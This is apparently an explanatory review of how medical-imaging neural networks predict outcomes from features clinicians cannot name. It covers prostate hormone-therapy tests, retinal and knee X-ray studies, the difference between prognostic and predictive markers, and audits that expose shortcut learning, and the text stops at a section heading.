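# Unknown image features found by neural networks as a guide to treatment decisions

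## Unknown image features and how they can influence treatment

Neural networks trained on medical images can predict how a patient's disease will develop, and in some cases how much a treatment will help, from patterns that no clinician has named. A neural network is a computer program with millions of numbers that are adjusted during training so that its output fits known examples. Nobody specifies which patterns the network should use, and those it comes to use during training are called learned features. An unknown feature is a learned feature that affects the prediction but that no clinician can name or reliably point out. Biopsy slides, X-rays and retinal photographs have all yielded such predictions, and a few already influence what treatment patients receive.

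Suppose a 71-year-old man is about to have radiotherapy for prostate cancer that has not spread. His cancer is intermediate-risk, for instance because a pathologist gave it a Gleason score of 7 (a grade for how abnormal the tumour's glands look). His doctor must decide whether to add about four months of androgen deprivation therapy (ADT), which suppresses male hormones. ADT reduces the spread of cancer on average. But Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* that most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases. ADT can also cause hot flashes, loss of libido and erectile function, muscle loss, osteoporosis and possibly harm to the heart and brain.

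The company Artera sells a test for this decision. A laboratory scans the man's stained biopsy into a whole-slide image, a high-resolution digital picture, and software combines it with his clinical data. According to Artera's *NCCN Favorable Intermediate Risk Example Test Report* (2026), a "positive" result means that he will likely benefit from adding ADT to radiotherapy, and a "negative" result means that he likely will not. Spratt (2022) said in an interview, *The Use of AI to Identify Predictive, Pathology-Based Biomarkers*, that many of the features behind the prediction "cannot be interpreted by humans". He suspected a combination of dozens of features, perhaps involving clusters of cells, fatty tissue or the way cells interact. So the man receives advice about a drug that has side effects, and nobody can explain that advice in terms of his own tumour.

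### From image to score

A whole-slide image takes up about a gigabyte, too much for a network to process in one piece. *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning* (Esteva, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the design from which the hormone-therapy test developed. Software cuts the image of the tissue into patches of 256 by 256 pixels and throws out blank or damaged ones. A network then turns each patch into a vector, here a list of 128 numbers. The network was trained by self-supervised learning, without diagnoses, outcomes or other labels. The training program made altered copies of each patch, and the network learned to tell whether two copies came from the same original.

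Next, the software averages the vectors of all the patches into 128 numbers per patient and adds six clinical values, including age, tumour stage and the blood level of prostate-specific antigen. It uses patient outcomes only in the last stage, when a second model made of many small decision trees searches for combinations of these 134 numbers that fit those outcomes.

Esteva and colleagues used this design to predict patients' outcomes, and Spratt and colleagues adapted it to predict the effect of ADT. They trained the last stage on 2,024 men from two trials, taking men who received short-term ADT from one and men who did not from the other. The model outputs a continuous score called "delta", which rises with the expected benefit. They counted scores above the 67th percentile as positive. Because the treated and untreated men came from different trials, differences between the trials could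 have been mistaken for an effect of ADT. The team therefore fixed the model's parameters and cut-off, then tested it on another trial that had assigned ADT at random.

Many newer systems replace the plain average with a weighted one. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the vector for the slide is z = Σ aᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the vector of patch i and aᵢ is its "attention" weight. The weights add up to 1, and the model learns them as it learns to make the final prediction, so some patches count much more than others.

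Nothing in this procedure ties the numbers to the terms pathologists use. Self-supervised training rewards the network for telling patches apart by any visible difference, whether in the glands, the tissue between them or the depth of the stain. The training objective compares whole vectors, and rotating all of them together in their 128-dimensional space would not change the comparisons, so no single number has a fixed meaning. The last stage then keeps whatever combination fits the outcomes. What a pathologist calls a "cribriform gland" might correspond to one number, a combination of forty, or none. The same is true of X-rays, where a word like "nodule" enters the model only if someone supplies it as a label.

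*A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that single dimensions in such models mix several meanings, and the signal for one cell type may lie across many directions. The team trained an additional network to split the models' vectors into cleaner features, grouped those features, and compared the groups with gene activity measured in the same tissue. Some groups closely matched known biology. For example, one from the model Virchow2 had a correlation of 0.81 with the marker genes of ovarian carcinoma cells. The vectors therefore contain recognisable biology, but a pathologist could not identify it by reading the individual numbers.

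### Degrees of "unknown"

People call all of these models "black boxes", which hides large differences in how much anyone knows about them.

Some models use known features, whether learned or chosen, that have names and that a pathologist can measure. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tumour grade predicted from the size of the nuclei, the number of dividing cells and the density of the glands. A pathologist can check each of these and disagree with the program's result.

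In other cases researchers know where the feature is but not what it is. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output, and researchers can check it by covering a coloured region to see whether the prediction changes. Innani and colleagues say that a map that passes this check has "causal validity". They distinguish this from "causability", which is whether the explanation gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding. A map can have causal validity without causability. For example, it may correctly mark a region of tumour without showing whether the prediction depended on the shape of the nuclei, their spacing or the colour of the stain.

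Sometimes researchers know only what a network's score correlates with. UroToday's *ASCO GU 2026* (2026) describes a study in which Amol Shetty, a bioinformatics scientist at the University of Maryland, compared Artera's prognostic score with gene activity in prostate tumours. Higher scores were associated with more fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells), weaker signs of certain immune cells, and more activity in genes that drive cell growth. These correlations make it more plausible that the score reflects the tumour, but they do not show which visible pattern the network responds to. The study also concerned a prognostic score in metastatic disease, so its findings may not apply to the hormone-therapy result in the opening example.

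Sometimes all anyone knows about a score is that it is predictive. This was nearly true of the hormone-therapy model in 2023. Spratt and colleagues calculated that the Gleason score and the image features together contributed more than 86% of the prediction, but this figure measures their weight without describing what the features are. For the earlier prognostic model, a pathologist had looked at 25 clusters of similar patches and described what the patches in each cluster had in common. The descriptions covered parts of the image data, but Esteva and colleagues left the features behind the predictions to future work.

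A feature that nobody can name is also a different problem from a program that a company keeps secret. Innani and colleagues use "transparency" only for disclosure, meaning whether outsiders have enough information to scrutinise, reproduce and monitor a system. A company could publish every parameter of its network without bringing pathologists any closer to naming the feature, or keep secret a program that only counts dividing cells. Disclosure is still useful because it lets other groups run the model on their own patients and look for faults.

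### Predicting an outcome and predicting a benefit

A prognostic marker indicates how a patient is likely to fare under a given treatment, while a predictive marker indicates how much a patient gains from one treatment compared with another. Researchers often confuse the two, and the terms don't help, because a prognostic marker also predicts something. The table gives the number of metastases within ten years per 100 patients for three invented markers.

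| Marker and result | Radiotherapy alone | Radiotherapy plus drug | Metastases prevented | Risk with drug ÷ risk without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 30 | 26 | 4 | 0.87 |
| A, low | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| B, high | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| B, low | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| C, positive | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.33 |
| C, negative | 12 | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |

Marker A is strongly prognostic, and patients with a high result are three times as likely to develop metastases as other patients. But it doesn't help decide who should get the drug, because the drug prevents four metastases per 100 patients in both groups.

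With marker B, the drug halves everyone's risk, but this prevents 20 events per 100 patients in the high-risk group and only 2 per 100 in the low-risk group. *Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power* uses the same figures to give the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one event, which is 5 at the higher risk and 50 at the lower. If the drug also seriously harmed 3 in 100 patients regardless of their risk, it would be a good choice for the high-risk group and a poor one for the low-risk group. Marker C is purely predictive. It separates patients whom the drug helps from those whom it does not, but it is unrelated to their outlook on radiotherapy alone.

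Cancer trials usually report a hazard ratio, the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another, where a value below 1 means fewer events. It is close to the ratio in the last column when events are rare, but differs more as they become common. For example, a constant hazard ratio of 0.5 would reduce a 40% risk to about 23%, not 20%. Because it is a relative measure, it also does not show the difference that matters most with marker B.

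Cuzick (2018), in *Prognosis vs Treatment Interaction*, gives a real example from chemotherapy for breast cancer, comparing women whose cancer had or had not reached the lymph nodes. In women under 50, the hazard ratios for recurrence were almost identical, at 0.63 and 0.64. In women aged 50 to 69, the relative benefit was, if anything, slightly smaller when the nodes were affected, but the absolute benefit was twice as large, at 1.6% a year against 0.8%. Cuzick concludes that for treatments without a specific molecular target, prognosis often matters more than whether the relative effect varies. *Cox proportional hazards regression in small studies of predictive biomarkers* is stricter, and argues that a marker can guide the choice of treatment only if there is a "qualitative" interaction, meaning roughly that the better treatment differs between the groups. The two positions are closer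 once side effects are counted, because the better choice can then differ between groups even without an interaction on the relative scale, as it does for Marker B.

Cuzick's argument does not, however, support the claim that a drug works in marker-positive patients and fails in the others. That claim needs a randomised trial that measures the marker in both arms, and a treatment-by-marker interaction test, which compares the two treatment effects directly, as *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* explains. A statistically significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other is not enough, because the second group may have had too few events. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* makes this point and adds that the result of the interaction test depends on the scale used to measure the effect. For Marker A, the drug's effect differs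 between the groups when measured as a ratio but is the same when measured as the number of metastases prevented.

### From a score to a treatment

The oldest approach is to set a risk threshold. Doctors estimate how likely a bad outcome is and treat patients above some level. American guidelines already handle ADT this way. According to *Trends in Androgen Deprivation Use in Men With Intermediate-Risk Prostate Cancer*, the guidelines recommended ADT for all intermediate-risk men having radiotherapy until 2018, and after that only for those in the "unfavorable" half of the category. An image score can replace or refine the older risk groups. The method combines a patient's predicted risk with a constant relative effect of treatment, which Steyerberg, Kent and van Klaveren call "risk modeling" in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*. The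 image feature only needs to be prognostic, provided the relative effect really is about the same for everyone.

A model can instead predict the benefit itself, an approach called "effect modeling". Artera's positive or negative result for ADT is an example. This is a stricter requirement, because the unknown feature has to track the response to a drug.

Artera's test also gives a risk estimate, from a separate algorithm, and the two results can favour different decisions. Wegener, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy*, saw this among 200 Australian men, 30 of whom had a positive result for ADT. Thirteen of the 30 also had a ten-year risk of distant metastasis below 3%, and 12 of those decided against ADT. Of the 17 whose risk was between 3% and 10%, 12 chose to have it. This is a sensible way to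 combine the two results, since even a large relative reduction in a very small risk prevents few metastases.

Doctors can also use an image score to select patients for further tests, then base the treatment decision on the test results. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Optimizing Diagnosis in Prostate Cancer*, image features may eventually help to pick out tumours for genetic testing, but they are not a substitute for that testing when doctors consider PARP inhibitors, drugs that exploit faults in DNA repair. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary test, but a miss can do more harm because an untested patient will not be offered the drug.

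### The two errors

Doctors who refuse to use an unknown feature may be discarding a real signal. Regina Barzilay, an MIT computer scientist who helped develop a model that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms, raised this objection in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, asking whether patients should go without the benefit "because our visual capacity is limited." In prostate cancer, the refusal would harm men who take ADT because of their risk group and gain nothing from it, and men who would have gained from it but never receive it. Other tests may not make up for the lost information. A researcher whom Hardner (2025) interviewed noted that Artera's score picks up features that molecular tests do not reflect, and that molecular tests pick up features that the score does not.

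Doctors who use the feature may be basing treatment on a false signal. The pattern may have fitted the training patients by chance, or it may be a shortcut, such as a trace of the hospital's scanner. A man with a false positive result then has months of side effects with no benefit. A false negative is usually worse, because the man goes without a drug that might have kept his cancer from spreading.

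A clinician who doubts a result based on a named feature can check the image for that feature, but this isn't possible when the feature is unknown. Charles Kahn, editor of the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, told Knowable Magazine that an unexpected finding may be no abnormality at all, or it may be something that the AI has picked up and the radiologist is missing. Looking at the scan again will not always settle which it is. Isaac Kohane, a physician and bioinformatician at Harvard, told Undark that he worried more about the rates of false positives and false negatives over time than about the black box.

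## Retrospective studies: what networks predict from images that clinicians cannot

The first evidence that medical images contain signals no clinician reads came from retrospective studies. In these studies, researchers take images already stored by hospitals or research projects and pair each one with something already known about the patient. They train a network on most of the pairs and test it on the rest. Such studies are cheap and can be very large. Between 2017 and 2021, several found signals that specialists had not known to look for.

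### Retinal photographs

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. These patients came from UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The team then tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS.

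The clearest result was for sex, which the network predicted with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has a characteristic than to a randomly chosen person who lacks it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's estimates of age in the British patients were off by 3.3 years on average, while guessing the mean age for everyone would have been off by 7.1. Specialists had not thought that sex or age could be measured from a retinal photograph.

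Other results were much weaker. The predictions accounted for 36% of the variation in systolic blood pressure, 13% in body mass index and 9% in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. Predicted blood pressure stopped rising once the true value passed about 150 mmHg, so the network was least informative about the patients with the highest pressure.

The team then trained a model to predict major cardiovascular events within five years. Only the UK Biobank data included these events, and only 150 occurred among the test patients. The model's AUC was 0.70, against 0.72 for SCORE, a European risk calculator, and both figures had wide margins of error. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.66. A network can estimate age from the same photographs to within a few years, so some of the model's accuracy probably came from age, which a doctor can simply ask for. To change a decision about preventive treatment,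 the photograph would have to add information to the recorded risk factors or replace missing ones. Risk factors are often missing. Poplin and colleagues cite an American registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had all the data needed to calculate a ten-year risk.

Ophthalmologists also reviewed saliency maps for 100 images without knowing which prediction each map belonged to. The maps tended to highlight blood vessels for age, smoking and systolic pressure, and the optic disc for sex. For body mass index, they highlighted nothing specific. The team made these maps with smaller, less accurate networks that it trained separately, so they are only indirect evidence about the networks behind the main results. The maps also don't show how the optic disc differs between men and women.

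The results for age and sex held in both test groups, one mostly white and the other mostly Hispanic and diabetic. But both sources had also supplied training images, so this was not external validation, which requires patients from places or studies not used in training. Other groups have since built more retinal models. *Integrating electrocardiogram and fundus images for early detection of cardiovascular diseases* (2025) lists RetiAGE, which estimates biological age, and Reti-CVD, which predicts cardiovascular disease. Reti-CVD again relied on UK Biobank data, and repeated success on one cohort is weak evidence of how well a model will work for patients elsewhere.

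### Knee pain that the X-ray grade misses

Doctors use the Kellgren–Lawrence system to grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on an X-ray. The grade reflects visible damage, such as bony spurs and a narrowed joint space, but it matches pain poorly. Many people with badly damaged knees have little pain, and many with mild damage have severe pain. In the United States, Black patients also report more pain than white patients with the same grade.

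One explanation is that stress or other circumstances outside the knee make the pain worse. Another is that the cause is in the knee but the grade doesn't measure it, which is plausible because researchers developed the grading system in the 1950s on white British patients. Treatment depends on which explanation is right, because psychosocial support addresses causes outside the knee, while physical therapy and surgery address causes inside it.

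Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes how Jure Leskovec, a Stanford computer scientist, and colleagues at several universities used a neural network to compare the two explanations. They had X-rays and pain scores from 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and set aside 1,295 of them for testing.

Their most important decision was what to train the network on. A network that learns to copy radiologists' grades will also copy whatever the grades leave out. Leskovec's team trained theirs to predict the pain that patients reported. During training it minimised

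(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

where Y is the patient's pain score, Ŷ is the network's prediction of it, and the Cⱼ are 19 ratings of the X-ray, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. The second term encouraged the network to learn medically meaningful patterns, and λ set how much that counted. Once trained, the network saw only the X-ray.

The team then measured how much of the difference in pain between groups remained after adjusting for either the radiologists' grade or the network's score. The table gives the differences in points on a 100-point pain scale.

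| Groups compared | Difference in pain | After adjusting for grade | After adjusting for network score | Share explained by grade | Share explained by network score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Non-graduates and graduates | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The improvement was smaller for individual patients. The network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, so both left most of it unexplained.

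To check whether the network was merely weighing familiar signs better than the grade does, the team adjusted for all 19 of the radiologists' ratings together. The relationship between the score and pain hardly changed. The ratings accounted for 73% of the variation in the score, and the rest came from something radiologists were not recording. When the team cut the score into five levels like the grade's, the two agreed on only 49% of knees. The score therefore ranked patients differently, and its advantage did not come from having finer steps.

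The score still predicted pain after adjustment for race, income and education, though its coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.83. It also did better than the grade within each racial, income and education group. These results are evidence against another worry, that the network had recognised which patients were Black, which networks can do from X-rays, and had predicted more pain for them on that basis. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those with worse scores were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits.

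The score explained more of the racial gap when the training set was diverse. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the score explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for diverse training sets of the same size.

These findings bear on who is offered a knee replacement. A surgeon must judge how much of a patient's pain comes from the joint and whether replacing it would help. Formal guidelines require only some damage on the X-ray, but in practice patients with higher grades are more likely to have surgery. Black patients in the study had 22% lower odds of knee surgery than other patients and about twice the odds of taking opioids.

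The team simulated a rule under which a knee is considered for surgery if the patient has severe pain and the X-ray shows severe disease. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% with the radiologists' grade to 22% with the network's score, although both methods classed the same total number of knees as severe. The researchers called this analysis speculative because they had not observed how surgeons made their decisions or whether the additional patients would have benefited from surgery.

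The study makes it likely that the standard grade misses painful damage and that this affects Black patients more. It does not show that all their additional pain comes from the joint. Leskovec claimed more in public, telling Stanford HAI that "the pain is in the knee" and that if it were not, even AI would fail to capture it. But an X-ray can also reflect factors outside the joint, such as body weight, and a network could use them to predict pain. The score still predicted pain, with a coefficient of 0.77, after the team adjusted for weight, age, smoking, drinking and previous injuries, but researchers can adjust only for what someone recorded. More than half of the racial gap remained even after adjusting for the score, and the team could not say which features of the knee the network was using.

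To test whether the result held at new sites, the researchers trained the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. The score then explained 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 43% originally and 7% for the grade. All five sites belonged to one research project, and ordinary clinics are a harder test. Chavoshi (2025) used X-rays of 17,157 patients with pain scores that clinicians had collected during routine care. That study compared other networks on the task, so it provides evidence about whether X-rays contain unrecorded information about pain but does not validate the 2021 score.

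Most later knee studies have predicted how the disease will progress. Gillani, von Eisenhart-Rothe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 such studies in *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, and only two predicted symptoms alone. Models that predicted knee replacement looked the most accurate, with a median AUC of 0.87, but the reviewers note that surgery also depends on access to care. A network trained on surgical records partly learns who is offered an operation. If Black patients receive fewer operations for the same pain, the network will tend to give them lower scores, and its high accuracy will hide the problem that the pain-trained network revealed.

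### Hormone receptors in ordinary breast slides

Breast cancer treatment depends partly on whether the tumour has receptors for oestrogen and progesterone and whether it has too much of a third receptor, HER2. Laboratories test for each with a separate antibody stain. Pathologists cannot read receptor status reliably from the ordinary stain that nearly every biopsy receives, although they know some tumour types tend to be positive or negative.

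Rawat, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learned tissue "fingerprints" classify breast cancers by ER/PR/Her2 status*, trained a network to recognise individual tumours, a task that needs no medical labels. They then used the patterns it had learned to predict receptor status, training on 939 American cases and testing externally on 2,531 from an Australian tissue bank. The AUC was 0.89 for the oestrogen receptor, 0.81 for progesterone and 0.79 for HER2.

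Their preliminary experiments showed that differences between laboratories can easily impair a network's performance. They tested the network on matching 208 tissue samples across two laboratories that had stained neighbouring slices of the same tissue. It matched 22% correctly. Adding more than 13,000 training images raised this only to 26%. Using the original small training set, but with each image recoloured to appear in both laboratories' colours, raised it to 43%.

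A Google team obtained less consistent results. In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021) stained slices in the ordinary way, scanned them, washed out the stain and applied the antibody stain to the same slices. Pathologists could then mark which regions of each ordinary image were receptor-positive. On slides from 36 outside sites, the AUC was 0.83 for oestrogen, 0.72 for progesterone and 0.58 for HER2, which is barely better than guessing. Pathologists disagree more about HER2 than about the other two, so unreliable reference labels may partly explain the low HER2 result.

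Gamble and colleagues also found that the networks had mostly learned features pathologists already knew. Predictions of oestrogen-positive status were associated with low-grade tumours, and negative predictions with immune cells in the tumour. The networks mostly extracted more information from these known features, whereas the knee score contained information that radiologists' ratings did not cover. Knowing the features also helped to expose a mistake, as the networks classed most patches from mucinous tumours, which contain pools of mucus, as hormone-receptor-negative, although other studies find that most of these tumours are positive.

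A doctor who doubts a prediction of receptor status can order the antibody stain, so the prediction is useful for catching laboratory errors. American guidelines already advise a second look when a stain result conflicts with the tumour's appearance. The prediction would be too inaccurate to replace the stain. Evidence that hormone-blocking drugs work in receptor-positive cancer applies to patients whose receptors a laboratory has measured, and a wrong prediction would either deny a patient such a drug or give it to someone unlikely to benefit.

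### Doing well on a drug and benefiting from it

Immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour, shrink advanced non-small-cell lung cancer in only about a quarter of patients. No laboratory stain can show for certain which patients will benefit. Doctors select patients partly by staining for PD-L1, a protein on the tumour cells, but some patients with little PD-L1 respond and many with a lot of it do not.

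Rakaee, Tafavvoghi and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Model for Predicting Immunotherapy Response*, trained a network called Deep-IO to predict from biopsy slides whether a tumour would shrink. They developed it on 614 American patients and validated it on 344 patients in Italy, the Netherlands and Britain. The AUC was 0.75 among 93 held-out American patients. It fell to 0.66 among the European patients, about the same as the 0.67 for PD-L1. Combining Deep-IO with PD-L1 gave 0.70.

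Deep-IO classified 71% of the European patients correctly at its standard cut-off. Calling every patient a non-responder would have been right 72% of the time, because only 96 of the 344 had responded. Deep-IO identified 28 of those 96 responders.

European patients whose network scores were above the median lived longer, and their cancers took longer to progress. After adjustment for PD-L1, general fitness and other factors, the hazard ratio for death was 0.53. Rakaee and colleagues describe the score as an "independent predictive factor" and suggest that it could guide treatment. But all 958 patients in the study received immunotherapy. Without a group that received chemotherapy or no treatment, the study can show only that the score is prognostic.

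Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of high-score patients and 30% of low-score patients given immunotherapy are alive two years later. If chemotherapy would have kept 55% and 15% alive, immunotherapy keeps an extra 5 in 100 high-score patients and 15 in 100 low-score patients alive. A doctor who reserved the drug for high scorers would be giving it to the group that gains less. If chemotherapy would instead have kept 30% alive in both groups, reserving the drug for high scorers would be right. A study in which everyone receives immunotherapy would produce the same data in both cases.

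Deep-IO was trained on tumour shrinkage, which is better evidence of a drug's effect than survival because advanced lung cancers seldom shrink on their own. However, the study counted patients with stable disease as non-responders, though a drug that stops a tumour from growing may have helped them. The usual choice is also between immunotherapy, chemotherapy and a combination, and a tumour that shrinks on one might also have shrunk on another. This problem is most serious for patients with moderate PD-L1, who usually receive both treatments. The team suggests that Deep-IO could identify those who can safely skip chemotherapy, but it bases this on 61 patients, none of whom received the combination.

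Some retrospective studies do include untreated patients. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to sort stomach cancers into four classes from CT scans, according to the immune cells and connective tissue around the tumour (*Biology-guided deep learning predicts prognosis and cancer immunotherapy response*, 2023). They then compared patients who received chemotherapy after surgery with those who did not. Chemotherapy was associated with a much lower risk of recurrence or death in the first class (hazard ratio 0.26) and a higher risk in the fourth (1.67).

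A predictive marker should produce this kind of contrast, but doctors had decided who received chemotherapy. Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching each treated patient with an untreated one whose recorded characteristics made them about equally likely to receive it, but matching cannot remove unrecorded differences. If the patients in the fourth class who received chemotherapy were frailer or sicker than those who did not, in ways missing from the files, chemotherapy would appear harmful even if it did nothing. The team's immunotherapy analysis had the same limitation as Deep-IO, since all 303 patients received immunotherapy.

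### What accuracy on stored images establishes

If a network given only an image predicts an outcome better than chance in patients who were not in its training data, the image must contain information about that outcome, at least in that population, even if nobody can explain the prediction. A weak prediction does not prove that the information is missing. The weak HER2 result, for example, could mean that the ordinary stain carries little information about HER2, or that the labels were too noisy for a network to learn from.

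A network may predict outcomes from a shortcut instead of from signs of the disease. If a hospital that treats sicker patients also uses a different scanner, the traces that scanner leaves in the images will predict outcomes in every test that uses the same hospitals. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test patients cannot reveal this, because both parts contain the same association.

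Testing elsewhere is a better check, but many researchers skip it. Of the 33 knee studies that Gillani and colleagues reviewed, 97% trained on the same dataset that Leskovec's team had used, and only 27% performed external validation. The median AUC was 0.81 in internal tests and 0.75 in external ones. *Multimodal AI in high-grade serous ovarian cancer* (Pelissier-Combescure, Villemin and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar problem in cancer research. Of the 31 studies in its tables, 14 tested their models on outside patients, 12 used only an internal split and 5 reported no validation group.

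A model with a good external AUC can still misestimate patients' risk, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks them. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* used one American cohort for training and another for external validation. During the study, 16% of patients in the training cohort had a knee replaced, compared with 9% in the validation cohort. A model trained on the first cohort could rank patients in the second perfectly and still overestimate nearly everyone's risk, which would matter to any doctor who offers treatment above a fixed risk threshold.

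Stored images also provide little evidence that a feature should change treatment, unless some patients received a different treatment for reasons unrelated to their prognosis. Familiar measurements can lack this evidence too. When Leskovec's team published its knee study, surgeons were already operating more often on patients with higher X-ray grades, but no trial had shown that the benefit of a knee replacement varies with how the joint looks on an X-ray.

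## Audits for shortcuts: when the unknown feature is an artefact

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the patient's disease. Many shortcuts are artefacts, traces of how the sample was stained or how the image was taken or stored. When the feature is unknown, clinicians cannot tell a shortcut from a sign of disease by looking, so researchers have devised audits to test for shortcuts. These audits have exposed serious faults in models that had looked very accurate.

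### How a shortcut enters a model

A shortcut starts with an irrelevant trait of the image that happens to go together with the outcome in the training data. For example, technicians place a metal token beside the patient to mark left or right, and a hospital that uses a certain token may also treat sicker patients. Training rewards any pattern that reduces the error, and a bright token is easier to learn than a faint shadow in the lung. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes this preference for easy patterns as "simplicity bias". When researchers test the network on other images from the same hospitals, the token still goes with the outcome, so relying on it raises the test score.

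Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34% at Mount Sinai and about 1% at the other two. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on images from NIH alone.

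The combined figure was higher because the hospital alone was a good predictor of pneumonia. More than 90% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH, so ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily learn to do this, since one that the team trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have helped much, because many other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the team divided each image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

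To check that the network was exploiting this, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
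| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Models that did better at the hospitals that supplied their training X-rays did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern holds in all five rows.

Training and using a model at one hospital does not avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later checked the images by hand.

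### COVID-19 models that failed on outside data

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so a network could predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites and negative X-rays from the NIH collection. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

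The team checked whether something other than shortcuts explained the gap in performance. Simpler networks did no better on the Spanish images. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so patients with normal-looking lungs were not the cause.

They then altered the images directly. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds, because patients were positioned differently in the frame in the two sources. The team also used generated images to look for other differences between the sources.

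A model trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also failed on outside data, so the failures can't be blamed only on a careless choice of sources. An outside test can also miss shortcuts that work in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about equally well in both. If hospitals everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed, from the front, the direction of the beam will predict severe illness everywhere. The team concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

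The training data for the hormone-therapy model carried a similar risk because the treated and untreated men came from different trials, which may have prepared their slides differently.

### Chest drains and the patient who is already treated

Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a drain, a tube that removes the air around the lung. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), found that most of the pneumothorax X-rays they examined already contained a drain. A network can therefore score well by finding drains. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026), the AUC in the 2019 work was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

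In an emergency department, a model that recognises a collapsed lung by its chest drain might miss patients who have not been treated yet, and those are the patients doctors need to find. Testing at another hospital would probably not reveal the fault, because hospitals everywhere use drains. Zech and colleagues make the same point about portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. A model that relies on such signs of medical practice may do well in every external test even if it only detects decisions doctors have already made.

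Many outcomes depend on doctors' earlier decisions. If a feature reflects something a doctor has already noticed and acted on, it can predict the outcome accurately without helping to guide the next treatment decision.

### Knee X-rays that "predicted" beer drinking

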